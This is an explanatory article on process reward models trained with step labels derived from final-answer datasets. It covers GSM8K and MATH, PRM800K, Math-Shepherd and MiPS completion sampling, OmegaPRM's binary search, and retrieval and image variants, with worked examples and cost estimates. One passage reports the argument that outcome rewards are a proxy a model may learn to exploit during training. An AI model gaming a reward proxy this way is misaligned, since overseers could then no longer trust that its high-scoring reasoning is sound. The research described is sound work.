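# Training process reward models on step labels generated from final-answer datasets

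## Final answers, reasoning steps and reward models

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model, usually built from a language model, that scores each step of a written solution. Researchers use the scores to choose among solutions sampled from a language model or to train the language model itself. Training a PRM requires solutions with each step labeled right or wrong, but most question-answering datasets contain only questions and their correct final answers. Since 2023, researchers have used those answers to generate step labels automatically. Most of this work concerns mathematics, where a program can check an answer with very little computation.

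### What a final-answer dataset contains

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) introduced the other standard dataset, MATH, which is harder. It contains 12,500 high-school competition problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each MATH solution ends in a boxed answer, so a program can extract answers, normalize their notation (0.5 and 1/2 count as the same) and compare them.

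In one GSM8K problem, Jeff and Brad split 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The task is to find how many dollars Jeff gets. The correct final answer in the dataset, called the reference answer, is 80. A 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on GSM8K wrote the solution below, in which each line is one step.

| Step | The model's solution | A reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|
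| 1 | Let x be Brad's share | correct |
| 2 | Jeff gets 4x | correct |
| 3 | 4x + x = 100 | correct |
| 4 | 5x = 100 | correct |
| 5 | x = 25 | wrong |
| 6 | Jeff gets 25 × 4 = 100 | sound multiplication of a wrong number |

A program compares 100 with 80 and returns an outcome label of 0. GSM8K has no equivalent of the right-hand column, and nothing in the record points to step 5.

Records in both datasets include a worked solution, but it follows only one of many possible routes, which limits its use as a source of step labels. GSM8K's solution to this problem divides 100 by 5 to get Brad's 20 dollars, then multiplies by 4. It never introduces an x, so the model's first three lines have nothing to match. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, tried an existing heuristic that labels steps by matching their intermediate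 numerical results. Choosing among sampled solutions with the resulting reward model left 15.9% of final answers wrong, compared with 14.1% using human step labels and 14.8% using outcome labels, which ignore the steps.

### Two kinds of reward model

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from outcome labels. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the mark. Write $y$ for the outcome label (1 if the final answer matches the reference answer, otherwise 0) and $r$ for the model's score, a number between 0 and 1. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy:

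$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORM}} = -\left[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right]$$

The solution about Jeff and Brad has $y = 0$. A score of 0.9 for it costs $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$, while a score of 0.1 costs only about 0.11. If the model cannot tell certain solutions apart, the score that minimises their average loss is the share of them that end correctly, and for this reason people read the score as a probability. (Cobbe and colleagues themselves used squared error, and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.)

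A PRM has a label $z_t$ for each step $t$, and produces a score $r_t$ from the prefix, meaning the question together with the solution up to and including that step. In the form that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, give, the loss for one solution is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'}\left[\,z_t \log r_t + (1-z_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\right]$$

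where $T'$ is the position of the first wrong step, or of the last step if no step is wrong. In the example $T' = 5$ and the labels are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. Step 6 plays no part, which spares everyone the question of what a sound multiplication of a wrong number deserves. Some versions of the loss run over every step instead. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, an early system for labelling steps by machine, use one of these.

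An ORM can score partial solutions as well as finished ones. The ORM of Cobbe and colleagues outputs a score after every token, and that of Uesato and colleagues after every step. During training, the target at every position is the outcome label of the whole solution, so all six lines about Jeff and Brad get a 0, including the four correct ones. An ORM and a PRM can therefore have the same architecture and the same form of output, and differ only in their training labels.

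The scores have two uses. In Best-of-N selection, a language model samples N solutions to a question, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards, and training makes the language model (the policy) more likely to write what scored well.

A baseline for best-of-N is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among the samples and needs no reward model. Raising N improves best-of-N only up to a point. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy rise until N reached about 400 and then fall. They suspected that a wider search finds more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

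### Why researchers wanted step labels

An outcome label of 0 indicates that a solution contains an error but, unlike a step label, doesn't show where. To generalize from the label, the reward model has to infer the error's location, a problem called credit assignment. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) pointed out that credit assignment gets harder on more difficult problems, because most sampled solutions contain an error and one more 0 adds little information.

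Outcome labels also reward bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly found six masks a day, then wrote that there are 2 days in a day, multiplied six by two and answered 12. Because 12 is correct, the outcome label is 1, and an ORM learns to score the whole solution highly, including the false statement.

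Lightman and colleagues also argued that process supervision is safer, because step labels from people reward reasoning that people endorse, whereas an outcome is a proxy that a model may learn to exploit during training. In 2022 it was still unclear whether supervising the steps improved final answers. Uesato and colleagues had found that process and outcome supervision led to similar final-answer error rates on GSM8K, but different rates of faulty reasoning.

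### How people labelled steps

To collect human labels, Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a GSM8K problem, its worked solution and a model's solution, and asked them to identify the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if reaching the correct solution would require undoing it. Steps before the mistake got the label "correct", and the mistaken step and all later ones got "incorrect". The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed or found the problem ambiguous, which left 1,560 solutions and 9,856 step labels.

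Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI worked on a far larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels, filtered from nearly 1.1 million, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. All the solutions came from one model based on GPT-4. Labellers saw the reference answer but no worked solution, so that they would not be biased towards one method. They marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading.

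In the main phase of collection, labellers stopped at the first negative step. This saved effort and kept the comparison with outcome labels straightforward, because both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, and step labels add only the position of the first error in a wrong one.

Lightman and colleagues accepted only labellers who agreed with the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of a screening set. They then mostly showed the labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because the PRM must have missed at least one error in each. As a result, only about 14% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct. In a later simulation, they estimated that one label on solutions chosen this way was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

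### The 2023 comparison of outcome and process supervision

Lightman and colleagues tested a PRM trained on PRM800K on 500 held-out MATH problems, with 1,860 sampled solutions to each. They reported that using the PRM to select a solution solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. This does not settle which kind of label is better, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM was trained on 100 random samples per problem, about ten times as much data, while the PRM's training data included the hand-picked wrong answers.

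A fair test needed both kinds of label on the same solutions, in quantities that human labelling could not supply at an affordable price. So Lightman and colleagues let the large PRM stand in for the human labellers and trained much smaller models on its verdicts. The base models for this experiment had used roughly 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and each set of solutions received three alternative kinds of supervision:

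- Process labels from the large PRM, up to the first step that it judged wrong. A step counted as wrong if the large PRM gave more than a 20% probability to a negative label.
- Outcome labels from the large PRM, which marked a solution correct only if it judged every step correct.
- Outcome labels from checking the final answer against the reference answer.

The researchers then compared the small reward models by Best-of-500 selection. Models trained on process labels performed best at every training set size, and models trained on outcome labels from the large PRM outperformed those trained on outcome labels from answer checking.

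The design separates two advantages that usually occur together. The large PRM's process and outcome labels rest on the same verdicts about the same steps, so the gap between their results measures the value of knowing where the error is. The gap between the large PRM's outcome labels and those from answer checking comes from solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which answer checking marks as correct and the large PRM can detect. Lightman and colleagues thought the large PRM's outcome labels were the more relevant baseline because MATH probably has more lucky right answers than other domains. They also suggested that Uesato and colleagues found a tie on GSM8K because a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and that the difference appears with more process labels.

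This result has two limits that matter for later work. Best-of-500 selection counts correct final answers, so the experiment did not measure whether the reasoning in the chosen solutions was sound. The large PRM was also trained on hundreds of thousands of human judgements, so the experiment showed that step labels of roughly human quality help, but not whether cheaper labels would.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Lee and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model under a common protocol and found that the PRM still performed better overall in mathematics, with PRM800K as training data. Across 14 domains, with step labels written by a language model, the PRM and the ORM performed about equally well. In a simulation, they also found that the PRM was particularly sensitive to errors in its step labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions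 about data coverage, reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than from process labels, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. That factor can still mean a lot more data, but the theorem suggests that the 2023 gap reflects particular algorithms and datasets more than any inherent advantage of process labels.

### From human labels to synthetic ones

In 2023 most people concluded that step labels were worth having, and the obstacle was the work of producing them. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) compares the work needed for step and outcome labels. With $N$ questions, $n$ sampled solutions per question and $m$ steps per solution, the work of labelling steps grows as $N \times n \times m$. Outcome labels need only the $N$ reference answers, because a program can check each solution's final answer against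 them.

Labelling the steps of GSM8K solutions by hand could take up to 4.7 million judgements, nearly six times the size of PRM800K, for a dataset of grade-school arithmetic. This figure assumes GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, the 100 samples per problem that Cobbe and colleagues used, and the 6.3 steps per solution in the data of Uesato and colleagues. Stopping at the first error reduces the number, but the judgements are slow. In one example record from PRM800K, a labeller took 278 seconds over a solution whose first error came in its third step. Harder subjects need more skilled labellers, and a new generator makes new mistakes that the old labels may not cover. Wang and colleagues gave the cost of human annotation as their reason for building Math-Shepherd without it.

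Math-Shepherd uses synthetic step labels. The question and reference answer come from the dataset, and a language model writes the solution. To label a step, a language model continues from that step to a final answer several times, and a program compares those answers with the reference answer. The label depends on how often they match, without a human or machine examining the step itself.

Other authors use the word more loosely. Lightman and colleagues called their small-scale experiment "synthetic supervision", but its labels came from a model that had learned from human step labels. In Lee and colleagues' 14-domain experiment, a larger language model read and judged each step. Math-Shepherd-style labels need no human step labels at any stage, so *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) describes them as requiring as much human labelling as outcome labels.

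People thus supply only one reference answer per question, and if that answer is wrong, every step label for the question is computed from a wrong answer. In a final check of a subset of GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues found that their contractors still disagreed about the answers to 1.7% of the problems.

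## Labelling a step by sampling completions from it

In Math-Shepherd's method of labelling steps, each continuation sampled from a step is called a completion (many papers say "rollout"), and the model that writes the completions is called the completer. The completer can be the model that wrote the solution or a different one.

### The algorithm

The basic version of the method runs as follows:

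1. Sample several solutions to each question.
2. Split each solution into steps, usually at the line breaks.
3. For each step $t$, give the completer the prefix (the question and steps 1 to $t$) and sample $N$ completions, each running to a final answer. The sampling has to be random, or all $N$ would be identical.
4. Compare each final answer with the reference answer, using the same program that computes outcome labels.
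5. Compute the label for step $t$ from the number of matches.

Write $a^*$ for the reference answer and $a_{t,1}, \dots, a_{t,N}$ for the final answers of the completions from step $t$. The soft label is the share that match:

$$z_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_{t,j} = a^*]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The hard label asks only for a single match:

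$$z_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_{t,j} = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Either one can take the place of $z_t$ in the PRM loss, since cross-entropy works with fractional targets too.

The soft label estimates the value of the prefix, which is the probability that this particular completer reaches the reference answer from that prefix. A low label means that the completer tends to fail afterwards, for whatever reason, and a different completer would give the same solution different labels. Nothing is left to complete after the last step, so its label is the outcome label of the solution.

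### A worked example

Suppose a model is asked how much money a baker takes in if she makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells three quarters of the rolls for 2 dollars each and the rest for 1 dollar each. The reference answer is 168. The model writes a five-step solution with a subtraction error in step 4, and a completer then tries eight times to finish the solution from each step.

| Step | Solution | A reader's verdict | Successes out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
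|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 8 = 96 rolls | correct | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2 | Three quarters of 96 is 72 | correct | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 72 × 2 = 144 dollars | correct | 5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 4 | 96 − 72 = 26 rolls remain | wrong | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 5 | 144 + 26 = 170 dollars | sound addition of a wrong number | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seven of the eight completions from step 4 continue with 26 rolls and miss the answer. The eighth recalculates a quarter of 96 as 24 and reaches the correct answer, 168. That one success gives the wrong step a hard label of 1, so the hard labels place the first error at step 5, one step too late. The soft label falls from 0.625 to 0.125 at step 4. If a step counts as correct only when its soft label exceeds 0.5, the soft labels correctly place the first error at step 4.

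The soft labels also fall across the first three steps, even though all three are correct. With eight completions, the standard error of a share near 0.75 is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 8} \approx 0.15$, so chance alone could easily produce a drop from seven successes to five.

More completions make a soft label more precise, but for a hard label they increase false positives (wrong steps labelled correct) while reducing false negatives (correct steps labelled wrong). If the completer succeeds from a given prefix with probability $p$, the hard label after $N$ completions is 1 with probability $1 - (1-p)^N$. A wrong step with $p = 1/8$ is therefore labelled correct 66% of the time at $N = 8$ and 88% at $N = 16$. A correct step in a hard question, with $p = 0.05$, is labelled wrong 66% of the time at $N = 8$ and 44% at $N = 16$.

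### Two independent versions

Two groups published this procedure within about two months of each other. In December 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues published Math-Shepherd, which defines a good step as one that has the potential to lead to the correct answer. They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that can rate a position by playing it out to the end many times.

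By that definition, the hard label for the baker's step 4 is arguably correct, since the answer was still reachable. The label is wrong if it is supposed to record step correctness, meaning whether the step is valid given what precedes it, which is closer to what OpenAI's annotators judged for PRM800K. Much of the later disagreement about sampled labels comes from people who want to measure step correctness but compute whether the answer is still reachable.

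To build the dataset, Wang, Li and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two generators, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and removed duplicates. The completer was LLemma-7B, an open language model specialised in mathematics, with $N = 8$. The dataset contains about 170,000 labelled solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained a PRM on the hard labels and used it to pick one of 256 solutions from each of three larger models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, and the MATH results use 500 test problems.

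| Generator | GSM8K: majority vote | GSM8K: ORM | GSM8K: PRM | MATH: majority vote | MATH: ORM | MATH: PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| LLemma-34B | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

The PRM performs best in every comparison, though often by a small margin. With DeepSeek-67B on MATH, it solves eight more problems out of 500 than majority voting. On GSM8K, the ORM already achieves most of the PRM's improvement over majority voting. The clearest evidence for step labels comes from LLaMA2-70B on MATH, where the PRM solves about 20 more problems than the ORM. The researchers also used the PRM to provide rewards for reinforcement learning.

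In February 2024, *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* described the same procedure under the name Model-induced Process Supervision (MiPS). The same version of Google's PaLM 2 wrote the solutions and completed them. The researchers considered this the hardest setting for the method because a more capable completer would give less noisy labels. They trained on soft labels, whereas Math-Shepherd used hard ones.

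MiPS also extended the method to MBPP, a set of entry-level Python programming problems. MiPS treated each line of code as a step. Because a problem can have many correct programs, it counted a completion as successful if the finished program passed the problem's hidden tests.

Compared with an ORM, the MiPS reward model raised accuracy by 0.67 percentage points on GSM8K, 4.16 on MATH and 0.92 on MBPP, averaged over five training runs. The ORM was trained on extra solutions to make up for having only one label per solution. The GSM8K gain amounts to about nine of 1,319 test problems, and the MBPP gain to about five of 500. The MATH gain is larger, but both reward models did worse than majority voting on that dataset. The researchers suspected this was because they had trained a small version of PaLM 2 to judge a large version's solutions.

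The two papers together showed that labels made without humans judging the steps could beat outcome labels at selecting answers, on several families of models. Their absolute scores are now outdated. In *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B solved 75.5% of the 500 MATH problems with no reward model. The best PRM result in the Math-Shepherd table is 47.0%, from a model nearly ten times the size with 256 attempts to choose from.

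### The cost in completions

With $Q$ questions, $n$ solutions per question, $m$ steps per solution and $N$ completions per step, the basic algorithm samples

$$C = Q \times n \times m \times N$$

completions. For GSM8K, the MiPS researchers used 5,000 problems, 32 solutions to each, an average of 4.5 steps and 32 completions per step:

$$5{,}000 \times 32 \times 4.5 \times 32 \approx 23 \text{ million}$$

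The last step of each solution needs no completions, and skipping it reduces the total to about 18 million. Training an ORM requires only the 160,000 solutions. For MATH, with 8,000 problems, 8 solutions per problem, 11 steps per solution and 8 completions per step, the total is about 5.6 million.

Those solutions were short. Reasoning models write at length before they answer, so labelling their steps takes much more computation. *TRACES* (2026), a study of how to cut such reasoning short, counted an average of 95 steps per MATH solution from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. On problems from AIME, a harder American competition, the average was 469 steps of about 28 tokens each. At eight completions per step, labelling one such AIME solution takes about 3,750 completions. If a completion is on average half as long as the whole solution, labelling that one solution takes roughly 24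 million generated tokens. The number of tokens grows with the square of the solution's length, because doubling the length doubles both the number of prefixes and the average length of a completion.

Using coarser steps, or sampling from only some of the steps, reduces the compute needed for labelling. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which takes the second approach and uses binary search to look for the first error.

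### Questions that require searching for documents

In retrieval-based question answering, a language model searches a collection of documents while it reasons. Datasets such as HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA contain questions that need facts from several documents, and they give a short reference answer for each question. To run the sampling algorithm on these datasets, we only need to define a step and choose a way to compare free-text answers.

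*ReARTeR* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a step as a sub-question, a decision about whether to search, any text retrieved, and a thought based on it. It sampled five completions and labelled a step correct if more than half succeeded. It used OmegaPRM's more efficient search to produce 167,716 labelled examples from 200 training questions in each of five datasets.

A completion counted as successful if its answer contained the text of the reference answer. This check is fast but can be very inaccurate. In their evaluation, Sun and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o's judgments of correctness. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, 55.4% of their own system's answers were correct by text matching and 53.4% by GPT-4o. For IRCoT, an older retrieval method, the figures were 49.2% and 11.4%. Step labels depend on the same kind of check, so a mismatch that large would affect the labels at every step.

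Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, changed the formula as well. They gave partial credit for answers and penalised long routes:

$$Q_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \, \alpha^{\ell_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap in words between the answer and the reference answer, $\ell_i$ is the total number of steps, and $\alpha$ is a decay factor of at most 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and exact matching, this is the ordinary soft label. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a perfect answer counts for 0.73 after three steps and 0.59 after five, so a valid step can score low because the solutions that continue from it are long. Zhang and colleagues used the scores to rank alternative next steps from the same prefix, and obtained 13,289 pairs of a better and a worse step from 4,603 questions. They kept any pair whose scores differed by at least 0.01, though a gap that small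 could often be sampling noise.

A more basic difficulty with retrieval is that the completer may be able to answer the question without it. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o mini produced the reference answer to 34.8% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions with no documents, and to 34.4% with standard retrieval. When the completer can answer a question without documents, its completions will still succeed after a search that returns an irrelevant page, so the useless search will get a good label.

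Recent retrieval work has moved towards having a language model judge steps by reading them. *ProRAG* (2026) still samples to explore different paths, but has GPT-4o decide which of two steps is better. GPT-4o agreed with human judgements on 96% of pairs, though only 50 were checked. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter model judge each step on its logic and on whether the retrieved text supported it, then trained a PRM on these judgements. They used the PRM to choose training examples for a question-answering model, which gave exactly the reference answer to 34.5% of questions on average over five datasets. A variant that chose its training examples by final answers alone reached 32.7%. The rest of the system stayed the same, so the difference of 1.8 percentage points is a fair measure of what the judgements added, although some of it may come from the larger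 judge's knowledge.

### Problems with images

The algorithm needs almost no change for mathematics problems with diagrams or questions about charts. The prefix includes the image, and the completer is a model that accepts images. Wang, Gao and colleagues sampled four solutions per question and 16 completions per step, and used the hard label. To limit computation, they merged neighbouring steps in solutions with more than 12, which made the location of an error less precise. Their dataset has about 400,000 solutions and 2 million labelled steps, which implies about 32 million completions.

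They also ran a well-controlled comparison with an ORM, trained on nearly the same solutions but with the step labels collapsed into one label per solution. When choosing among eight solutions from InternVL2.5-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the PRM scored 2.4 points higher than majority voting and 1.5 points higher than the ORM on average over seven benchmarks. With 128 solutions, the leads were 3.1 and 4.3 points. The PRM's score kept improving with more solutions, while the ORM's fell below that of majority voting.

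The dataset has since grown. According to *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), version 1.1 has 3,174,394 labelled steps in 565,096 solutions, which required about 51 million completions at 16 per step. It stores the number of successes for each step, so users can compute whichever label they prefer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* trains its baseline PRM on the soft labels, while *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) labels a step correct if at least one completion succeeds.

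*MM-PRM* (2025) generates about 747,000 step labels from only 10,000 school mathematics problems with images, using a search based on OmegaPRM. On 500 held-out problems of the same kind, choosing among 16 solutions with the resulting PRM raised accuracy from 33.9% to 42.8%. On problems from international olympiads, accuracy rose from 15.4% to 24.0%. Both gains are relative to a solution picked at random, which is easier to beat than majority voting.

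### What a dataset must have

The first requirement is a reference answer that a program can check, or a substitute such as the tests in MBPP. If several answers are acceptable and the dataset lists only one, completions that reach the others count as failures and lower the labels of good steps. *MM-PRM* therefore filtered its problems for unique, verifiable answers. A dataset of essay questions would need another way to judge the final result.

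The answer should also be hard to guess. Half of the 10,000 problems in *MM-PRM* are multiple-choice. On a question with four options, a completer that guesses at random will succeed a quarter of the time from any prefix, so a worthless step gets a soft label of about 0.25. The hard label is much less reliable, because the chance of at least one lucky guess is 90% with eight completions and 99% with 16. Numerical answers, as in GSM8K, largely avoid this problem.

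The questions must be neither too hard nor too easy for the model that writes the completions. If it never solves a question, every step gets a 0 and the labels cannot separate good steps from bad ones. If it almost always succeeds, even after a mistake, nearly every step gets a 1. Sun and colleagues therefore had the model try each question several times before they labelled any steps. They dropped the questions it always solved, passed those it never solved to the stronger GPT-4o, and dropped any that GPT-4o could not solve either. Replacing their whole labelling procedure with plain sampling lowered their GPT-4o mini system's final accuracy by 0.4 to 2.2 points, depending on the dataset. The filtering accounts for only part of that difference, because the full procedure also included the search for the first error.

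## Finding the first error with fewer samples

Sampling completions from every prefix produces more labels than a PRM needs. PRM800K's labellers stopped at the first wrong step, and the PRM trained on their labels still selected answers well, so a labelling algorithm only has to find that step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, an algorithm that finds the first wrong step by binary search.

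### Binary search

The algorithm starts with a solution whose final answer is wrong and samples completions from its midpoint. If at least one completion reaches the reference answer, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If every completion fails, it searches the first half. Each test halves the steps that could contain the first error, until only one remains. That step gets a label of 0, and the steps before it count as correct.

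For a solution with 16 steps and eight completions per test, labelling every prefix takes 16 × 8 = 128 completions. The search takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ tests, or 32 completions. The gap widens with length. Labelling a 469-step solution to an AIME problem takes about 3,750 completions with the basic algorithm and 72 with the search.

The saving in generated text is similar. Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*, derived the expected number of tokens for each method. With $m$ steps of $\bar{s}$ tokens each and $N$ completions per test, and assuming that the first error is equally likely to fall anywhere, the costs are

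$$T_{\text{every prefix}} = N\bar{s}\,\frac{m(m-1)}{2}, \qquad T_{\text{search}} = N\bar{s}\,\frac{m}{2}\log_2 m$$

For 16 steps of 40 tokens and eight completions, that is 38,400 tokens against 10,240.

### Cutting a solution into steps

Most labelling systems split solutions into steps at line breaks or by a similar rule. *PACR* (2025), which rewards a model when its confidence in the reference answer rises from step to step, starts a new step at each line break and at each full stop followed by a space. Such rules take almost no compute, but a line can contain a whole derivation or half an equation.

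In OmegaPRM, any run of consecutive tokens can be a step. The researchers had noticed that many steps in the Math-Shepherd dataset were not coherent units, and they guessed that a PRM doesn't need coherent units. They ended each search when the remaining piece was shorter than one-sixteenth of the average solution length. With binary search, dividing a solution into 32 pieces instead of 16 adds one test, or eight completions, while labelling every prefix would take another 128.

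*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) splits solutions into steps wherever the model that wrote them gave the next token a low probability. It sets the probability threshold so that 2% of tokens become cut points, which gives about six steps in a 300-token solution. The cuts tended to fall inside mathematical expressions, at the choice of a noun and just before the final answer. Probabilities were usually very high at line breaks, so a line break is a poor sign of a decision point. The 2% figure has a weak basis, since it comes from a popular psychology book's estimate of how much human thinking is deliberate.

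Liu and colleagues labelled these steps with eight completions each and used the hard label. Building the data cost less than 70% as much as for two earlier open PRMs, and their better PRM selected answers more accurately than both in three of four comparisons. It lost on MATH500, a standard set of 500 held-out MATH problems, with solutions from one of the two generators. Liu and colleagues attributed this loss to the rival PRMs having trained on other problems from the MATH test set. Since the PRMs also differed in their training solutions, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the cut points.

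### Growing a tree of solutions

Each binary search finds one error and generates several batches of completions along the way. OmegaPRM keeps these completions because each one with a wrong answer is another solution in which to find an error. It stores them in a tree and searches it with an adapted version of the Monte Carlo tree search used in the Go program AlphaGo.

Each node $s$ is a prefix. It stores the completions sampled from that prefix, their success rate $z(s)$ (the soft label), a visit count $n(s)$ and a score for each completion. The score of completion $r$ is

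$$Q(s,r) = \alpha^{\,1-z(s)} \cdot \beta^{\,\text{len}(r)/L}$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $L = 500$ tokens. The first factor favours wrong answers reached from promising prefixes. If seven of eight completions from a prefix succeed, the eighth contains a mistake that the model usually avoids, and the researchers expected a PRM to learn most from such mistakes. The second factor penalises long completions. For a wrong completion of 250 tokens, the score is 0.87 if $z(s) = 7/8$ and 0.52 if $z(s) = 1/8$.

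To avoid searching the same few prefixes repeatedly, the algorithm adds an exploration term:

$$U(s) = c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{s'} n(s')}}{1+n(s)}, \qquad c = 0.125$$

After 16 total visits, this term is 0.5 for a prefix the algorithm has never visited and 0.125 for one it has visited three times. The unvisited prefix with $z(s) = 1/8$ then totals 1.02 and narrowly overtakes the promising one, which totals 0.995.

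The algorithm takes the completion with the highest total and runs a binary search on it. Prefixes that pass a test become new nodes, and their completions join the pool of candidates if some succeeded and some failed. The algorithm repeats this for up to 100 searches per question. When two neighbouring nodes are one step apart, the step between them becomes a training example.

Before building any trees, the researchers sampled 32 solutions to each of 12,000 MATH questions and dropped the questions that the model always or never solved. A question that the model solves only 5% of the time still has an 81% chance of passing this filter, and all eight completions from a correct step in it can easily fail.

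### What the extra labels are worth

With the same computing budget, labelling every prefix produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million. The researchers credited this 75-fold gain to the binary search and the reuse of completions. With 16 pieces per solution, the search reduces the number of tests by a factor of only four, so most of the gain presumably comes from reuse. But labels from one tree concern the same question and often share their opening lines, so a PRM probably learns less from another branch of the same tree than from a new question. The researchers trained on a random tenth of the labels.

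Redundancy is also common in datasets without shared trees. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* examined the 3.2 million sampled labels in VisualPRM's dataset. A PRM trained on a random quarter of the solutions came fairly close to one trained on all of them, given the same number of training updates. A 10% subset matched the full dataset when the selection favoured solutions that had both right and wrong steps and whose "correct" steps had high soft labels. Fewer than 8% of the solutions had both kinds of step, so most of the dataset offered little contrast between them. OmegaPRM favours wrong answers from promising prefixes, which should help with this problem, but we can't tell how much from the number of labels.

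Selecting answers is a better test. The Google DeepMind researchers sampled 64 solutions per problem and chose the final answer by weighted vote, with each solution's weight equal to the product of its step scores. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Labels used to train the PRM | Gemini Pro, MATH500 | Gemini Pro, GSM8K | Gemma 2 27B, MATH500 | Gemma 2 27B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
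| None (unweighted vote) | 67.2 | 92.7 | 54.7 | 90.6 |
| Math-Shepherd's dataset | 67.2 | 92.7 | 57.4 | 90.5 |
| Every prefix, labelled with Gemini | 67.2 | 91.8 | 55.2 | 91.4 |
| PRM800K (human labels) | 67.6 | 92.9 | 57.2 | 91.7 |
| OmegaPRM | 69.4 | 93.6 | 58.2 | 92.2 |

In the headline result, Gemini Pro improved from 51% to 69.4% on MATH500. Voting alone accounts for 16.2 of the 18.4 points, and the PRM adds the other 2.2, or 11 problems out of 500. OmegaPRM's labels give the best result in every column of the results table, ahead of human labels. For Gemini Pro, part of that lead may come from training the PRM on that model's own solutions, whereas PRM800K's solutions came from a different model.

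### When a completion recovers from an error

Binary search finds the first error only if every test gives the right result. It assumes that no completion started after the error succeeds and that at least one started before it does. A completer that corrects mistakes breaks the first assumption. If even one completion from the midpoint recovers from an earlier error, the search continues in the wrong half.

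Suppose an eight-step solution goes wrong at step 3. The table shows how many of eight completions would succeed from each prefix.

| Last step of the prefix | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the prefix contain an error? | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Successes out of 8 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

1. The search tests step 4. One completion recovers, so steps 1 to 4 count as correct and the search continues in steps 5 to 8.
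2. It tests step 6. No completion succeeds, so the first error must be at step 5 or 6.
3. It tests step 5. No completion succeeds, so step 5 gets the 0.

The real error at step 3 now has a label of 1, though the search never tested that step. Labelling every prefix would have put the first 0 at step 3, because the lucky success doesn't come until step 4.

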